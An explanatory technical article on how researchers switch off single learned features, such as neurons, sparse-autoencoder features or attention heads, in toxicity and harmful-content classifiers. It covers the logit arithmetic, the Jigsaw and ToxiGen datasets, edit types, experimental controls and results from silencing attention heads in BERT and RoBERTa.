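# Suppressing single learned features in text classifiers for harmful content

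## Harmful-content classifiers and the features they learn

A harmful-content classifier is a model that labels or scores text for toxicity, abuse, hate or another harm. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments, and chatbot operators use them to screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies. During training, a classifier learns internal features, which are directions or units whose activation tracks some property of the text, such as the presence of an insult. Some papers also call the input words "features", but here the term refers only to internal features. Researchers can switch off or amplify a feature while the model runs and compare the labels or scores before and after.

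Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, give the example comment "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles", which their classifier labels toxic. Suppose an auditor finds a feature in such a model that is strongly active on this comment and on many other insults, sets it to zero, and runs the comment through again. The label may stay the same, perhaps because other features carry the same evidence. It may change to non-toxic, which suggests that the label depended on the feature. If the model has more than two labels, the comment may also move to another category. *Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026), a study of models that take images together with text, distinguishes benign, implicitly toxic and explicitly toxic content, so probability can in principle move from "implicit"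 to "explicit" while the content stays flagged. The auditor also has to rerun harmless comments, because the same change can make the model mislabel comments it had classified correctly.

### From text to verdict

Most current classifiers are transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately. The numbers produced at any stage are called activations. BERT-base, the base version of a language model Google released in 2018, uses vectors with 768 entries and has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 110 million parameters.

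At the end, a last layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each label, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. For two labels it is

$$p(\text{toxic}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{toxic}}}}{e^{z_{\text{toxic}}} + e^{z_{\text{benign}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{toxic}} - z_{\text{benign}})}}$$

where $z_{\text{toxic}}$ and $z_{\text{benign}}$ are the two logits. Only the gap between them matters. The operator then compares the probability with a threshold and flags whatever lies above it. As Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, point out, many classifiers return only the score and leave the threshold to the user, and the choice can drastically change how a model appears to perform.

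This arithmetic affects how to interpret a suppression experiment. A gap of 2 gives a probability of 0.88. If switching off a feature lowers the gap by 1, the probability falls to 0.73, so the comment is still flagged at a threshold of 0.5 but no longer at 0.8. If a comment has a gap of 8 and switching off a feature lowers it by 3, the probability falls only from 0.9997 to 0.993 and the label does not change at either threshold, even though the feature contributed more to the gap.

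One of the two common kinds of classifier in this field is the fine-tuned encoder, which starts as a general-purpose model such as BERT or the closely related RoBERTa. The developer attaches a new output layer and continues training on labelled comments. *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting filter as a rule that passes a text $y$ if its predicted harm probability $B(y)$ is at most the threshold $\tau_B$ and removes it otherwise.

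A guard model is a large language model used as a moderator. It receives the text with an instruction about what to look for, and it answers in words. Meta's Llama Guard 2, which has 8 billion parameters in 32 layers, generates "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token. Meta has since released Llama Guard 3 (2024) and the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 (2025), both of which *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) cites. The calculation resembles the encoder's. The language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the gap between the logits for "safe" and "unsafe" plays the same role as the gap in the formula above. Kuamr and colleagues, who work for a guardrail vendor, estimate that language-model moderators are typically five to ten times slower than ordinary classifiers, and they stress that results depend heavily on how the instruction is worded. An auditor who switches off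 a feature under one instruction therefore cannot assume the same result under another.

### Jigsaw and ToxiGen

The features a classifier learns depend on its training data, and two datasets are especially common. Both are large collections of comments released by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, and papers tend to call either of them "Jigsaw". The older one consists of English Wikipedia talk-page comments, with 159,571 for training and 63,978 for testing according to TensorFlow, the machine-learning library that distributes a copy. Each comment has a yes-or-no label that follows the majority of its annotators. The newer one, Civil Comments, holds about two million comments that readers left on some 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017. Its toxicity label, according to TensorFlow's documentation, is the fraction of annotators who called the comment toxic,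 so converting it to a yes-or-no label requires a cut-off. Furniturewala and Zubiaga describe their Jigsaw data as Wikipedia comments, but they almost certainly used Civil Comments, because they cite the 2019 release and their 20 identity groups match the Civil Comments annotations.

Borkan and colleagues define toxicity as anything rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation, and they concede that the judgement is subjective. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) reports that 7.99% of the dataset's 1,999,516 comments are toxic. This imbalance inflates a classifier's accuracy. The models that Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained on Jigsaw reach 93–95% accuracy on a test set with the natural share of toxic comments, 7.9%, but a program that labelled every comment harmless would score 92.1%. On a test set with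 equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, the same models reach 78–80%, which is a better measure of what they have learned.

To build the ToxiGen dataset, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them toxic. For each group, they assembled one set of hateful and one set of harmless example sentences, and GPT-3 wrote more like them. By their count, 98.2% of the statements are implicit, meaning they contain no profanity, slurs or swearwords. One toxic example describes a group as "bred to be good at sports and entertainment". For 14,174 of the statements, they also used an existing toxicity classifier to steer GPT-3's choice of words towards hateful sentences that the classifier scored as benign and harmless ones that it scored as toxic.

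A ToxiGen statement is labeled toxic if GPT-3 was imitating toxic examples when it wrote it. Human annotators judged 94.5% of the toxic examples they checked to be hate speech, so labeling this way makes the labels only slightly less accurate. The larger difference from Jigsaw is that individual words rarely reveal toxicity in ToxiGen. Furniturewala and Zubiaga call Jigsaw the more lexically predictable task, and there a word like "imbeciles" can be enough to identify a toxic comment. A feature that fires on insulting words could therefore help a classifier a great deal on Jigsaw, but it would almost never fire on ToxiGen.

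### Neurons, directions and SAE features

The simplest candidate for a feature is a neuron, a single unit in one of the model's layers. In *Interpreting Neural Network Hate Speech Classifiers*, Wang (2018) studied neurons in a pre-transformer network that sorted tweets into hate speech, merely offensive language, and neither. For each of 100 units near the output, she collected the tweets that activated it most. Some units had a clear meaning, such as one for the pattern "you" followed by a noun phrase. One fired on sports references and another on tweets in Dutch, apparently because the dataset came from a Twitter search for hate keywords that included "yankee" and "hoe", which is also an ordinary Dutch word. Many units were too general to interpret or made no sense.

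A direction is a more flexible candidate than a neuron. If $\mathbf{x}$ is the vector of activations for one token, a direction is another vector $\mathbf{d}$ of the same length, and the activation of the feature is how far $\mathbf{x}$ extends along $\mathbf{d}$. A neuron is the special case in which $\mathbf{d}$ has a single non-zero entry. Researchers turned to directions because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. The usual explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions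 that are almost at right angles to one another.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a way to recover those directions without deciding in advance what to look for. An SAE is a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the version that many later papers build on. The encoder computes the activation of each feature $i$:

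$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

and the decoder rebuilds the original activations from the features:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the model's activation vector for one token, with $D$ entries, and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ is its reconstruction. $F$ is the number of features in the dictionary. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i,\cdot}$ is row $i$ of the encoder's weight matrix, and $b^{\text{enc}}_i$ is a learned offset for feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$, column $i$ of the decoder's weight matrix, is the feature's direction in the model's activation space, and $\mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}}$ is a constant vector that the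 decoder adds. Suppressing feature $i$ means deleting its term from the sum.

Training minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{average of } (R + \lambda S), \qquad R = \sum_{j=1}^{D} (x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{F} w_i\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

The average runs over the training activations. $R$ penalises bad reconstructions by summing the squared errors across the $D$ entries of $\mathbf{x}$. $S$ is the total feature activity, with each feature weighted by $w_i$, the length of its direction $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much $S$ counts. The penalty on $S$ makes the autoencoder sparse by pushing it to represent each token with few features. Some researchers impose sparsity directly by keeping only the $k$ largest feature activations.

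Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to a BERT classifier that sorts news articles by topic. This classifier is similar in architecture to a toxicity classifier, but it deals with a different subject. The SAE expands 768 activations per token into 6,144 features, exactly 8 of which can be active at once. Templeton and colleagues used up to 34 million features for the chatbot model Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. Their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If the unexplained part contains evidence of harm, deleting a feature would not remove it.

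The features have no names at first, so a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most and proposes a description. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review tests in which SAEs did worse than simple methods at detecting a concept specified beforehand, and they argue that the strength of SAEs is finding concepts nobody had thought to specify. If they are right, an SAE is more useful for finding unsuspected cues, and an auditor who already suspects a particular cue may do better with a simpler tool.

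Since the autumn of 2026, researchers have challenged the case against neurons. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and calls the wider argument a working hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reports that larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly intact, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest, but it does not yet test the 90% figure.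 This work makes single neurons reasonable candidates for suppression again, and finding them does not require a second network.

### Why researchers switch features off

All the methods so far find features by what activates them. Kerrigan and colleagues take the articles that activate a feature and count how often the classifier assigned them each label. One of their features fires on sports statistics, and the classifier gives a high probability to "Sports" whenever it does. The classifier could be reaching that label from other things in the same articles, such as team names, players and the word "season", so this correlation doesn't show that the feature produces the label. Templeton and colleagues therefore trust an interpretation only if the concept is present when the feature is active and changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour in the way the interpretation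 predicts.

Wang found several units that detect a common sexist insult, but none that clearly separated its hateful use from its colloquial use. Such units will be active on much hate speech whether or not the final label depends on them. She also intervened on the input, replacing one word of a tweet at a time with a placeholder and recording how the probabilities changed. This test can identify the words a label depends on, but not the internal features, because removing one word changes many features at once.

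This distinction matters most in practice for mentions of minority groups. Borkan and colleagues note that toxicity models have wrongly associated words such as "gay" and "muslim" with toxicity, and the data show why. Hartvigsen and colleagues report that in one earlier dataset, more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people are labeled toxic. A classifier trained on such comments may well contain one feature for insults and another for mentions of the group, and both will be active on hateful comments about that group. Their activations alone do not show which feature the classifier relies on. If the auditor zeroes the identity feature and harmless comments about the group are no longer flagged while hateful ones still are, the feature was causing false alarms. If the hateful comments also pass as harmless, the classifier was relying on the mention of the group to catch them.

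Few researchers have set a single feature to zero in a text-only harmful-content classifier. Furniturewala and Zubiaga, for example, silenced whole attention heads, each of which may carry many features. Other evidence comes from guard models that take both images and text, and from classifiers for emotion or occupation.

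## How a suppression experiment is run and read

In a suppression experiment, the researcher edits the activations at one layer, lets the remaining layers run, and compares the logits with those from an unedited run on the same text. Any difference comes from the edit. Deciding whether that difference is evidence about the feature is harder, because there are several ways to switch a feature off and to score the result.

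### The edit

Write $\mathbf{h}$ for the activation vector of one token (the $\mathbf{x}$ of the SAE formulas), $f_i$ for the activation of feature $i$, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ for its direction, the decoder column $\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}$. The SAE does not rebuild $\mathbf{h}$ exactly, so $\mathbf{h} = \hat{\mathbf{x}} + \mathbf{e}$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is the reconstruction error. To move the feature from $f_i$ to a chosen value $c$, Templeton and colleagues change its term in $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ and leave the other terms and $\mathbf{e}$ alone. The edited vector is then

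$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + (c - f_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

When $c = 0$, this becomes $\mathbf{h} - f_i\mathbf{d}_i$. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) uses this form to zero features in Google's Gemma language models. If the feature is a neuron, the edit overwrites one number.

When the edited layer feeds directly into the output layer, the edit changes the gap between the toxic and benign logits by $(c - f_i)(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$, where $\mathbf{w}$ holds the weights the output layer uses to compute that gap. This is the change in the feature's activation times a fixed weight. When more layers follow, they may amplify, block or partly reverse the change, so the researcher has to run the model to measure the effect.

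Zeroing sets $c = 0$. An SAE feature is off on most tokens, so the later layers often operate with it at zero. Setting to the mean replaces the activation with its average over some reference texts. That makes sense for neurons and attention heads, which are rarely at exactly zero, but a sparse feature's average is a small positive number that the feature may rarely take. Scaling multiplies the activation by a constant, so $c = s f_i$. Clamping fixes $c$ at the same value on every text. Templeton and colleagues give their clamp values as multiples of the feature's highest activation on the SAE's training data, and they also use negative values, which the encoder could never produce.

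Projecting out a direction removes everything that $\mathbf{h}$ has along it:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h}\cdot\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i)\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is $\mathbf{d}_i$ scaled to length 1. This usually removes more than zeroing does, because the directions of related features overlap. In the chatbot model Qwen3-1.7B, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, measured a cosine of 0.24 between a philosophy-of-mind feature and a feature for wonder. If both have directions of length 1 and both are active at 1, together they contribute 1.24 along the first direction. Zeroing the first feature subtracts 1. Projection subtracts 1.24 and takes part of the second feature with it. It also changes tokens on which the feature was off. Its advantage is that it needs no SAE, only a direction.

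The same words and numbers can mean different edits in different papers. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested SAE features in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. They call their edit "clamping", but they define the new activation as the old one plus the old one times a coefficient, which is scaling. A coefficient of −1 would set the feature to zero, and the −2 they use to suppress talk of coffee turns the activation into its negative. Read literally, this definition means the edit cannot affect a token on which the feature is off. Yet a coefficient of 10 on a feature for regret made the model continue a neutral opening about summer in a sorrowful tone, so either the feature was already faintly active or the software did not follow the definition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen add a fixed multiple of the direction, up to 1,000, to vectors with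 an average length of about 1,577. Readers have to convert edit strengths before comparing them across such papers.

### A toy classifier

A classifier with three features is enough to show how these edits affect a verdict. Suppose the gap between the toxic and benign logits is

$$z = -2 + 3 f_{\text{insult}} + 2 f_{\text{slur}} + 0.5 f_{\text{you}}$$

where $f_{\text{you}}$ is active on text in the second person, each feature is either 0 or 1, and the probability of "toxic" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The table gives that probability for three comments. For the third row of edits, it assumes that 8% of the reference comments contain an insult, so that the mean activation is 0.08.

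| Edit | Insult, slur and "you" | Insult and "you" | "You" only (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Insult zeroed | 0.62 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Insult set to its mean | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Insult doubled | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.18 |
| Insult clamped to 1 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Insult and slur zeroed | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Zeroing the insult feature lowers $z$ by 3 in both comments that contain an insult, but whether their labels flip depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the comment without a slur flips to benign, while the one with a slur still scores 0.62 and stays toxic. At 0.7, both flip. At 0.9, only the comment with the slur flips, because the other scored 0.82 before the feature was zeroed and was never flagged. A flip rate therefore means little without the threshold, and the researcher should also say whether it covers all texts or only those the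 classifier flagged before the feature was zeroed.

Averages hide these differences. In an equal mix of the two insulting comments, the mean probability falls from 0.89 to 0.40. This looks like a general loss of the toxic label, but half the comments keep it at a threshold of 0.5. If nine in ten of the insulting comments also contained a slur, the mean would end at 0.58, which would suggest that no labels had flipped even though one in ten had. Including texts on which the feature was never active makes the average change smaller still. If only 8% of a test set contains an insult, an average drop of 0.49 on those comments becomes a drop of 0.04 over the whole set.

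Doubling the insult feature doesn't change the harmless comment's score, because the feature's value there is zero. Clamping the feature to 1 raises the score from 0.18 to 0.82, so the classifier flags the comment. Templeton and colleagues produced a comparable false alarm in Claude 3 Sonnet, which generates text. They gave the model correct Python code and clamped a feature for code errors to three times its maximum, and the model continued with an invented error message. Clamping a feature at a high value therefore tests whether it can produce a verdict. To test whether the classifier needs the feature for its normal verdicts, experimenters have to remove it from texts where it is active.

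Setting the feature to its mean can also cause false alarms, and how many it causes depends on the reference texts. If half the comments in the reference set contain an insult, the mean is 0.5, and the harmless comment's score rises from 0.18 to 0.50. Researchers often balance their toxicity test sets this way, so using a mean from such a set partly switches the feature on in harmless text.

The example also shows signal collapse and redundancy, two outcomes that an auditor needs to tell apart. In the comment with an insult but no slur, zeroing the insult feature causes signal collapse. The score drops to 0.18, the same as for a harmless comment addressed to "you", and with this bias no comment can score below 0.12. In the comment with both an insult and a slur, the two features are redundant. The score is 0.62 without the insult feature, 0.82 without the slur feature, and 0.18 without either.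 At a threshold of 0.5, zeroing one feature alone does not change the classification, so someone who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. The toy classifier cannot show compensation, in which later parts of a model restore some of what the edit removed, because it has no later layers.

An example of class shift needs a third label. Let $z$ now be the logit for "explicitly toxic", fix the logit for "benign" at 0, and suppose that other evidence in the comment containing the insult and "you" gives "implicitly toxic" a logit of 1. Before the edit, the probabilities are 0.55 for explicit, 0.33 for implicit and 0.12 for benign. Zeroing the insult feature changes them to 0.06, 0.69 and 0.25. The comment is still flagged because the combined probability of the two toxic labels is 0.75, down from 0.88. A researcher who recorded only the explicit score would mistake this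 for signal collapse.

Benign damage shows up only on harmless text. The false alarms from clamping are one example, but suppression can also cause it. Suppose the classifier also has a feature for quotation marks, with a weight of −3, which lowers the score when someone quotes an insult in order to complain about it. Such a comment, if it contains "you", scores 0.18 with the quotation feature active and 0.82 with it zeroed. Zeroing any of the three original features could not do this damage, because their weights are all positive and removing them can only lower the score.

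### Choosing which feature to suppress

The toy classifier has visible weights and few features. A real SAE has thousands or millions of features, and each suppression needs its own run of the model, so researchers usually test a shortlist. An obvious way to choose it is to take the features that are most active on the text. Templeton and colleagues checked how well activation predicts a feature's effect, using two prompts in Claude 3 Sonnet. In one, the model had to complete a statement about how a man called John feels after saying he wants to be alone. In the other, it had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played. They zeroed every active feature in turn, one token position at a time, and recorded the change in the logit gap between the expected answer and an alternative, such as "Sacramento" against "Albany". The correlation between a feature's activation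 and its effect was only 0.12.

They did much better with attribution, which estimates the effect of zeroing without doing it:

$$a_i = f_i\,(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient of the logit gap with respect to $\mathbf{h}$, so $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i$ is how fast the gap changes as the activation moves along the feature's direction. Attribution assumes that this rate stays constant as the feature is reduced to zero. One gradient calculation covers all features, and the attributions had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured effects. On the Kobe Bryant prompt, eight of the ten features with the highest attribution were also among the ten with the largest measured effects, compared with three of the ten most active features. The feature for California, one of the five with the largest effects, ranked only 97th by activation. Templeton and colleagues call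 this prompt somewhat cherry-picked, and two prompts cannot show how well attribution works on toxic comments.

An auditor who uses attribution on a classifier should apply it to the logits and consider the probabilities afterwards. In the toy classifier, the insult feature's attribution to the logit gap is 3, which matches the true drop exactly. On the comment with all three features, its attribution to the probability is 0.09, but the true drop is 0.35, because the probability curve is nearly flat at 0.97 and steepens as the gap shrinks.

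Researchers also have good reason not to choose features solely by how well they separate the two classes. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) tested the equivalent in GPT-2 small, an early text-generating model, which had to supply the recipient's name in sentences where two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. For each of ten features that respond to a particular name, Munigety compared the effect of zeroing the feature with its selectivity, meaning how much more active it is when that person is the recipient than when the person is the giver. The correlation was −0.56. The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active in the recipient role, and zeroing it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. The feature for "Jane" was only 19 times as active, but zeroing it caused a drop of 1.16. With ten features, a correlation of this size could well be chance, so the result does not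 establish that selective features matter less.

Munigety also found that the effect of zeroing a single feature depends on wording. When the sentences changed from "When … went to" to "After … arrived at", with some further rephrasing, the ten features still activated strongly, but the average effect fell from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. If toxicity classifiers behave similarly, an auditor who confirms a feature's role in one phrasing of an insult could overestimate its role in another.

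Feature labels can also be misleading. Ronge and colleagues found a feature that was automatically labelled "references to coffee" but also fired on "coffin". When they suppressed it, the model completed a sentence about a funeral with "casket" instead of "coffin". An auditor who zeroed a feature labelled "insults" might similarly remove evidence about unrelated words with similar spelling, and would notice only by testing texts that contain those words.

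### Random features and strong edits

If an auditor zeroes a feature and the toxic label disappears, the label may have depended on what the feature represents, or a similar-sized edit to almost anything else in the model might have had the same effect. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested the second possibility in Gemma-2-2B, another text-generating model, with questions about state capitals, books, products and paintings. They grouped features by concept and tried to swap one answer for another, for example by scaling the features for one state by −2 and those for a second state by 20. As a control, they repeated each swap with random features, matched to the labelled ones in number and distribution across layers.

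| Questions | Old answer gone, labelled features | Old answer gone, random features | New answer appears, labelled | New answer appears, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

On three of the four topics, random features removed the old answer more often than the labelled ones did. Unlike the random features, the labelled ones sometimes produced the intended new answer. These interventions suppressed some features and boosted others, so zeroing a single feature should disturb a model far less. The result is still a problem for toxicity research because, in a classifier with two labels, anything that lowers "toxic" raises "benign", which leaves no specific new answer to look for. Researchers therefore need other evidence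 that the edit did more than disrupt the model.

Strong edits can also cast doubt on a result. Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range to get an interesting change, perhaps because related features did not change with it. But at about 100 times the feature's maximum observed activation, in either direction, Claude 3 Sonnet typically produced nonsense, such as one token repeated forever. Most of their experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum.

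Breakdown can also be hard to notice. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen took a Qwen feature labelled as the model's disclaimer about being an AI and added its direction at five strengths while asking questions such as whether the model was sentient. Disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of the answers with no edit. They fell to 3.1% at −1,000, which fits the label, but also to 34.4% at +500 and to zero at +1,000. The answers at +500 passed a standard check for very short or looping text, but they had less than half their usual variety of words, and only 12 of 96 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without the edit. For a second feature, about metaphysical questions, 88.9% of the outputs at +1,000 were word loops or jumbled tokens, so the fall in philosophical vocabulary at that strength came from breakdown.

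After an edit, a classifier may give a toxicity score of 0.05 because the evidence of toxicity is gone or because the later layers are receiving activations unlike any in training. A researcher can't tell which from the score alone, whereas a text generator's output can be inspected for signs of damage. Zeroing a single sparse feature is less likely to produce such unusual activations than the edits above, because it cannot push the feature outside its normal range, but the remaining combination of features may still be unusual.

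The effect of an edit also depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1, Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers. Edits in early layers tended to make the output chaotic, and edits in late layers tended to have little effect. They based this on examples rather than a systematic count, but the finding means that a null result at one layer is weak evidence about the others.

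### Token position and reconstruction error

A feature can fire on many tokens of a text, and researchers who measure its effect at only one usually choose the token where it fires hardest. Noël found that the measured effect depends heavily on which token is used. He trained six SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, all from the same starting point but each with one setting changed, such as the learning rate or the order of the training text. He then zeroed matching features and measured how far the model's next-token probabilities moved. Differences between positions for the same feature accounted for 67.4% of the variance in the measured effects, more than the feature, the SAE and their interaction combined.

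The SAE determines where a feature fires most strongly, so two SAEs can lead researchers to measure the same feature at different tokens. Any two of Noël's six SAEs agreed on the strongest token for only 13.9% of features. Part of their apparent disagreement, 7.6% of the variance, fell to about zero once he measured them all at the same tokens. The problem is milder for a classifier that produces one output per text, because the researcher can edit every token at once, as Templeton and colleagues do when they steer. But the effect then also depends on how many tokens the feature fires on, and a long comment full of insults receives a much larger total edit than a short one.

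Which features appear to have more effect can depend on how a researcher accounts for the size of the edit. Noël compared the rarest features in a trained SAE with similarly rare features in a random one. The trained SAE's features had about 0.7 times the effect in raw terms, but about 1.7 times the effect when divided by the size of the edit. The raw effect shows what happens when the feature is removed, so an auditor who wants to know whether a comment will still be flagged needs that number. The divided effect shows how sensitive the model is to the feature's direction, and is more useful for comparing a strong feature with a weak one.

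Reconstruction error can affect the result in two ways. If the researcher keeps the error term $\mathbf{e}$, as in the formula above, the edit changes only the chosen feature, but any evidence of toxicity in $\mathbf{e}$ remains. If the researcher instead passes the SAE's reconstruction to the rest of the model, $\mathbf{e}$ is removed, and the verdict may change before any feature is suppressed. With an SAE that leaves as much unexplained as the ones for Claude 3 Sonnet, this change could well be larger than the effect of suppressing one feature.

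The reconstruction error can also vary across a text. In the Gemma SAE that Noël examined, the reconstruction had a cosine similarity of about 0.93 with the original on ordinary tokens but only 0.44 on the special token at the start. Including that token lowered the explained variance from 0.863 to −3.5, which is worse than replacing every vector with the average. The error at the starting token is worth checking in encoders such as BERT, because their output layer commonly uses that token to classify the text. BERT processes it differently from Gemma, so the reconstruction may be better or worse.

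### Controls

The distortion measurements above all come from models that generate text. The arithmetic of edits and thresholds also applies to classifiers, but researchers have to measure the size of each distortion again in the classifier they are studying. They should build checks into the study's design, starting by choosing features on one set of texts and testing them on another, because the feature with the largest effect among thousands will owe part of that measured effect to chance. The test set should include reworded versions of the harmful texts, as well as harmless texts that activate the feature. Zeroing an inactive feature changes nothing, so any edit would look safe if the harmless texts were all bland comments.

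Random controls need similar care. In the news classifier that Kerrigan and colleagues studied, a feature drawn at random is active on about one token in 768, so zeroing it nearly always does nothing, and almost any feature looks important by comparison. A fair control is active on the same texts, at the same layer, and produces an edit of about the same size. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used 50 random directions, matched to the real edits by how much each stretched and turned the activation vector. If a feature's effect exceeds that of all 50 controls, the probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 51. Even matched directions reduced vocabulary variety by about a third in Qwen, so researchers should not assume that random edits are harmless.

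The baseline should be the model with everything in place except the suppression. If the experiment runs on the SAE's reconstruction, the edited model should be compared with both the unedited reconstruction and the original model. Testing several levels between the feature's full activation and zero gives a response curve, like the ones researchers have drawn for the image-and-text guard LlavaGuard. A smooth decline is easier to attribute to the feature than a sudden drop at one extreme setting. Repeating the test with a second SAE, at the same layer and on the same tokens, shows whether the result depends on the particular SAE used.

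The report should give the logits for every label on each text before and after suppression, along with the layer, the tokens edited and the value of $c$. Readers can then compute flip rates at their own system's threshold and see whether the probability moved to "benign" or to another harmful label.

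## Silencing one attention head in BERT, RoBERTa and Llama Guard 2

Furniturewala and Zubiaga ran one of the few suppression experiments on text-only toxicity classifiers. They silenced attention heads, which are model components rather than single features, so their results can show which parts of a classifier carry evidence of toxicity but not what that evidence is.

For each token, an attention head scores every token in the text for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens:

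$$\text{head}_i = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{Q_i K_i^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V_i$$

The head compares the rows of $Q_i$ and $K_i$ to get the scores and averages the rows of $V_i$. Each row has length $d$, which is 64 in BERT-base. A layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into 768 numbers per token, multiplies them by a weight matrix, and adds the result to the token's vector. Zeroing a head replaces its 64 numbers with zeros on every token. A head can add to the activations along 64 directions, compared with one for an SAE feature.

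Most heads probably serve several functions. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention layers of GPT-2 Small, which, like BERT-base, has 144 heads. They inspected the ten features most closely tied to each head and estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. If BERT's heads are similar, zeroing one could remove evidence of insults along with, for example, information about grammar.

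### Zeroing 144 heads one at a time

Furniturewala and Zubiaga trained four classifiers, one BERT and one RoBERTa on each of Jigsaw and ToxiGen, using 50,000 texts per classifier. They then zeroed each head in turn and reran the classifier on 10,000 test texts, half of them toxic. They ranked the heads by the change in cross-entropy loss, which for one text is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\left[y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\right]$$

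where $p$ is the predicted probability of "toxic" and $y$ is 1 for a toxic text and 0 for a harmless one. The loss rises when the classifier becomes less confident in the right answer, even if the label stays the same. The table gives the head whose removal raised the loss most in each classifier. L9H5 is head 5 in layer 9, counting from zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Head | Rise in loss | Fall in accuracy |
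|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 78.35% | L9H5 | 0.132 | 5.03 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 79.88% | L6H1 | 0.178 | 11.58 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.40% | L11H2 | 0.020 | 0.55 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 85.98% | L4H1 | 0.011 | 0.54 points |

Silencing one of the 144 attention heads in the RoBERTa Jigsaw classifier lowers its accuracy from 79.88% to 68.30%, on a test where guessing would score 50%. The researchers tested every head, so the other 143 serve as controls. A single head stands out in each classifier on Jigsaw, but none does on ToxiGen. The largest drop on ToxiGen is 0.54 points, or 54 texts out of 10,000, and it may partly be due to chance because it is the largest of 144 effects.

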